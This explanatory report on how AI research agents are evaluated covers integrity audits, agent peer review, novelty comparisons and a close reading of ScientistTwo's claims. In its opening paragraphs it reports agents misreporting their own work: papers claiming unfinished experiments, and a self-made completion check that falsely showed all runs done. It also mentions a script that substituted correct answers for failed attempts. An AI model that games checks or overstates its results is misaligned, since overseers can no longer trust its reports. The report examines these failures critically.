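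The integrity result looks inconsistent with the shadow evaluations because the two teams counted different things. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception, while Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any conflict with its code or records, including careless ones. All 15 of Claude Opus 4.8's papers failed on integrity here because they did not match their code, and nine also claimed work that the agent had not completed.

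The scientists set the standard, and GPT-6 Astra judged whether each paper met it, grading each one four times. Astra was also the most successful agent, so its lead would be more convincing if a model from another company had confirmed it.

Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the runs and found that the agent had been too lenient with its own work in 58. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four variants of a method at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It built its completion check from the schedule instead of the plan, so the check reported that all 41 runs were finished even though four planned experiments were missing. A developer who counts an agent's own checks as independent evidence will miss errors like this one.

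### What 936 agents could check, and what they could not

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a November 2026 preprint that compares agents as checkers and as sources of ideas. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. They also founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each.

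Reviews based only on the text barely distinguished faulty drafts from corrected ones. The journal's referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those openly mentioned the limitation. Testing criticisms by running code was far more informative. An editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. The headline conclusion failed in 77 of 156 cases where the criticism was major, and in 24 of 120 where it was minor. Reading the code also helped the journal's editor, who in 15 minutes found a serious fault in each of three waiting papers, including a script that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

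Code cannot show whether a paper's conclusion follows from its numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was none. This is a mistake because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The data-shift agent in the shadow evaluations made much the same mistake.

The evidence on new ideas is less solid. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) put novelty in its headline, but the measured gap was small. In the comparison with 202 human preprints, two Gemini models rated the agents' studies 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale and 2.01 points higher for rigour. The models were given only the text, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups in the same project failed a simple test with scrambled words.

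The gap is larger when we count what the papers contributed. In continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without erasing old ones, 90% of 166 human papers introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. But leading conferences had accepted all of the human papers, and nobody had filtered the agents' studies that way. The agents also got as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, which gave them less reason to look for a fix. They probably did have fewer new ideas, but this comparison exaggerates the difference.

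### Reading a developer's claim

A policymaker will more often meet a developer's announcement than an independent test. ScientistTwo, from Google Cloud, is a good one to practise on because its developers published a lot of detail. On the project's website, Pfister and six colleagues state that it beat the best human method on 86 of 107 research problems, by 25.2% on average. They add that its papers outscored accepted human papers under two LLM reviewers and passed four integrity audits, and they call the results "fully verified and reproducible". Five questions help to sort out claims like these:

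- Who or what judged the work, and did they see the code and data or only the paper?
- Did the same judge help to train the agent, or to choose and revise its work?
- How many attempts did the developer make, and how did it pick the ones it reports?
- What was held out, and did anyone make choices after seeing results on it?
- Which experts looked, who chose them, and did they know which work was the AI's?

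The figure of 86 out of 107 comes from measured performance, so it is good evidence that the new code does better on those benchmarks. The developers also report the 21 failures, which makes the denominator clear. But ScientistTwo tries many ideas for each problem, tunes the promising ones until they beat the published result on the full benchmark, and picks the best. Some of the gain may therefore be luck, or may apply only to those datasets. The human researchers could also tune their methods on the same benchmarks, so the comparison isn't entirely one-sided. Tests on new datasets, chosen after the method was final, would show how much of the gain is general.

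The average gain is also easy to misread, because it covers only the 86 successes and a few very large gains raise it. The median gain among the successes was 7.7%.

The review scores illustrate why the second question matters. ScientistTwo revises each paper using comments from an LLM reviewer called ScholarPeer. The developers kept the other reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, out of the process. Pfister gives both reviewers' ratings after each round of revision, for 49 papers on problems from the ICML conference:

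| Rounds of revision | ScholarPeer: rating | ScholarPeer: accepted (%) | Stanford: rating | Stanford: accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 46.9 | 5.6 | 49.0 |
| One | 6.9 | 79.6 | 5.8 | 73.5 |
| Two | 7.6 | 93.9 | 5.7 | 69.4 |

The first round of revisions seems to have improved the papers, since the Stanford reviewer, which was not used in that round, accepted many more of them afterward. The second round raised only the score used to guide the revisions. The Stanford reviewer's acceptances fell from 36 papers to 34, which could easily be chance but shows no further improvement.

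The two reviewers also disagree about how ScientistTwo's ICML papers compare with the human papers it started from. ScholarPeer rated ScientistTwo's papers higher, by 7.6 to 6.9, while the Stanford reviewer rated the human papers higher, by 6.1 to 5.7. The website's comparison mentions only ICLR and NeurIPS, although ICML supplied 64 of the 107 problems. The human ICML papers set a high standard because the conference had selected them as highlights, and the developers acknowledge in the paper that ScientistTwo has not reached that level.

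The Stanford reviewer is held out, but that does not make it accurate. It reads only the paper, and in Zhang and colleagues' study it barely separated accepted human papers from rejected ones. In the shadow evaluations it was the most lenient reviewing tool and recommended accepting early drafts, while the experts firmly rejected the final papers. Its 72.1% acceptance rate for ScientistTwo's 86 papers is therefore weak evidence of their quality.

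The integrity audits are more useful. They checked whether the code reproduces the reported numbers and follows the rules of the task, whether the references exist, and whether the paper describes the code correctly. All 49 papers in the published counts passed. Here too, ScientistTwo had already used similar checks to correct its work. Without those corrections, one of 50 solutions broke the rules, 19 of 1,840 references failed the reference check, and 11 of 50 papers misdescribed their code.

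Using the same kind of check twice does less harm in this case. A reference that exists improves a paper even if the agent was trained to include it, whereas a higher rating from ScholarPeer may not mean the paper is better. The larger problem is that "verified" here means that a paper matches its code, which leaves open whether the experiment was a good one. A study whose test data overlapped with its training data, as in the AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper, could still reproduce perfectly, follow its stated method and cite only real papers.

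Nine experienced human reviewers also looked at 33 of the papers. They rated ScientistTwo's papers about equal to accepted human papers overall, better on the range of experiments and slightly worse on method. This is the best evidence that the papers are competitive, because it comes from people and the system was not revising its work to raise their ratings. The averages don't show how much the reviewers agreed, whether they knew which papers were the AI's, or whether they examined the code.

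The researchers who wrote the 107 original papers are best placed to fill these gaps, because they know the problems and the weak points of their own methods. Running ScientistTwo on all 107 problems would cost about $400,000, at an average of $3,765 each. Paying ten of those researchers to spend several days with the code and try the new methods on data of their own choosing would cost much less.
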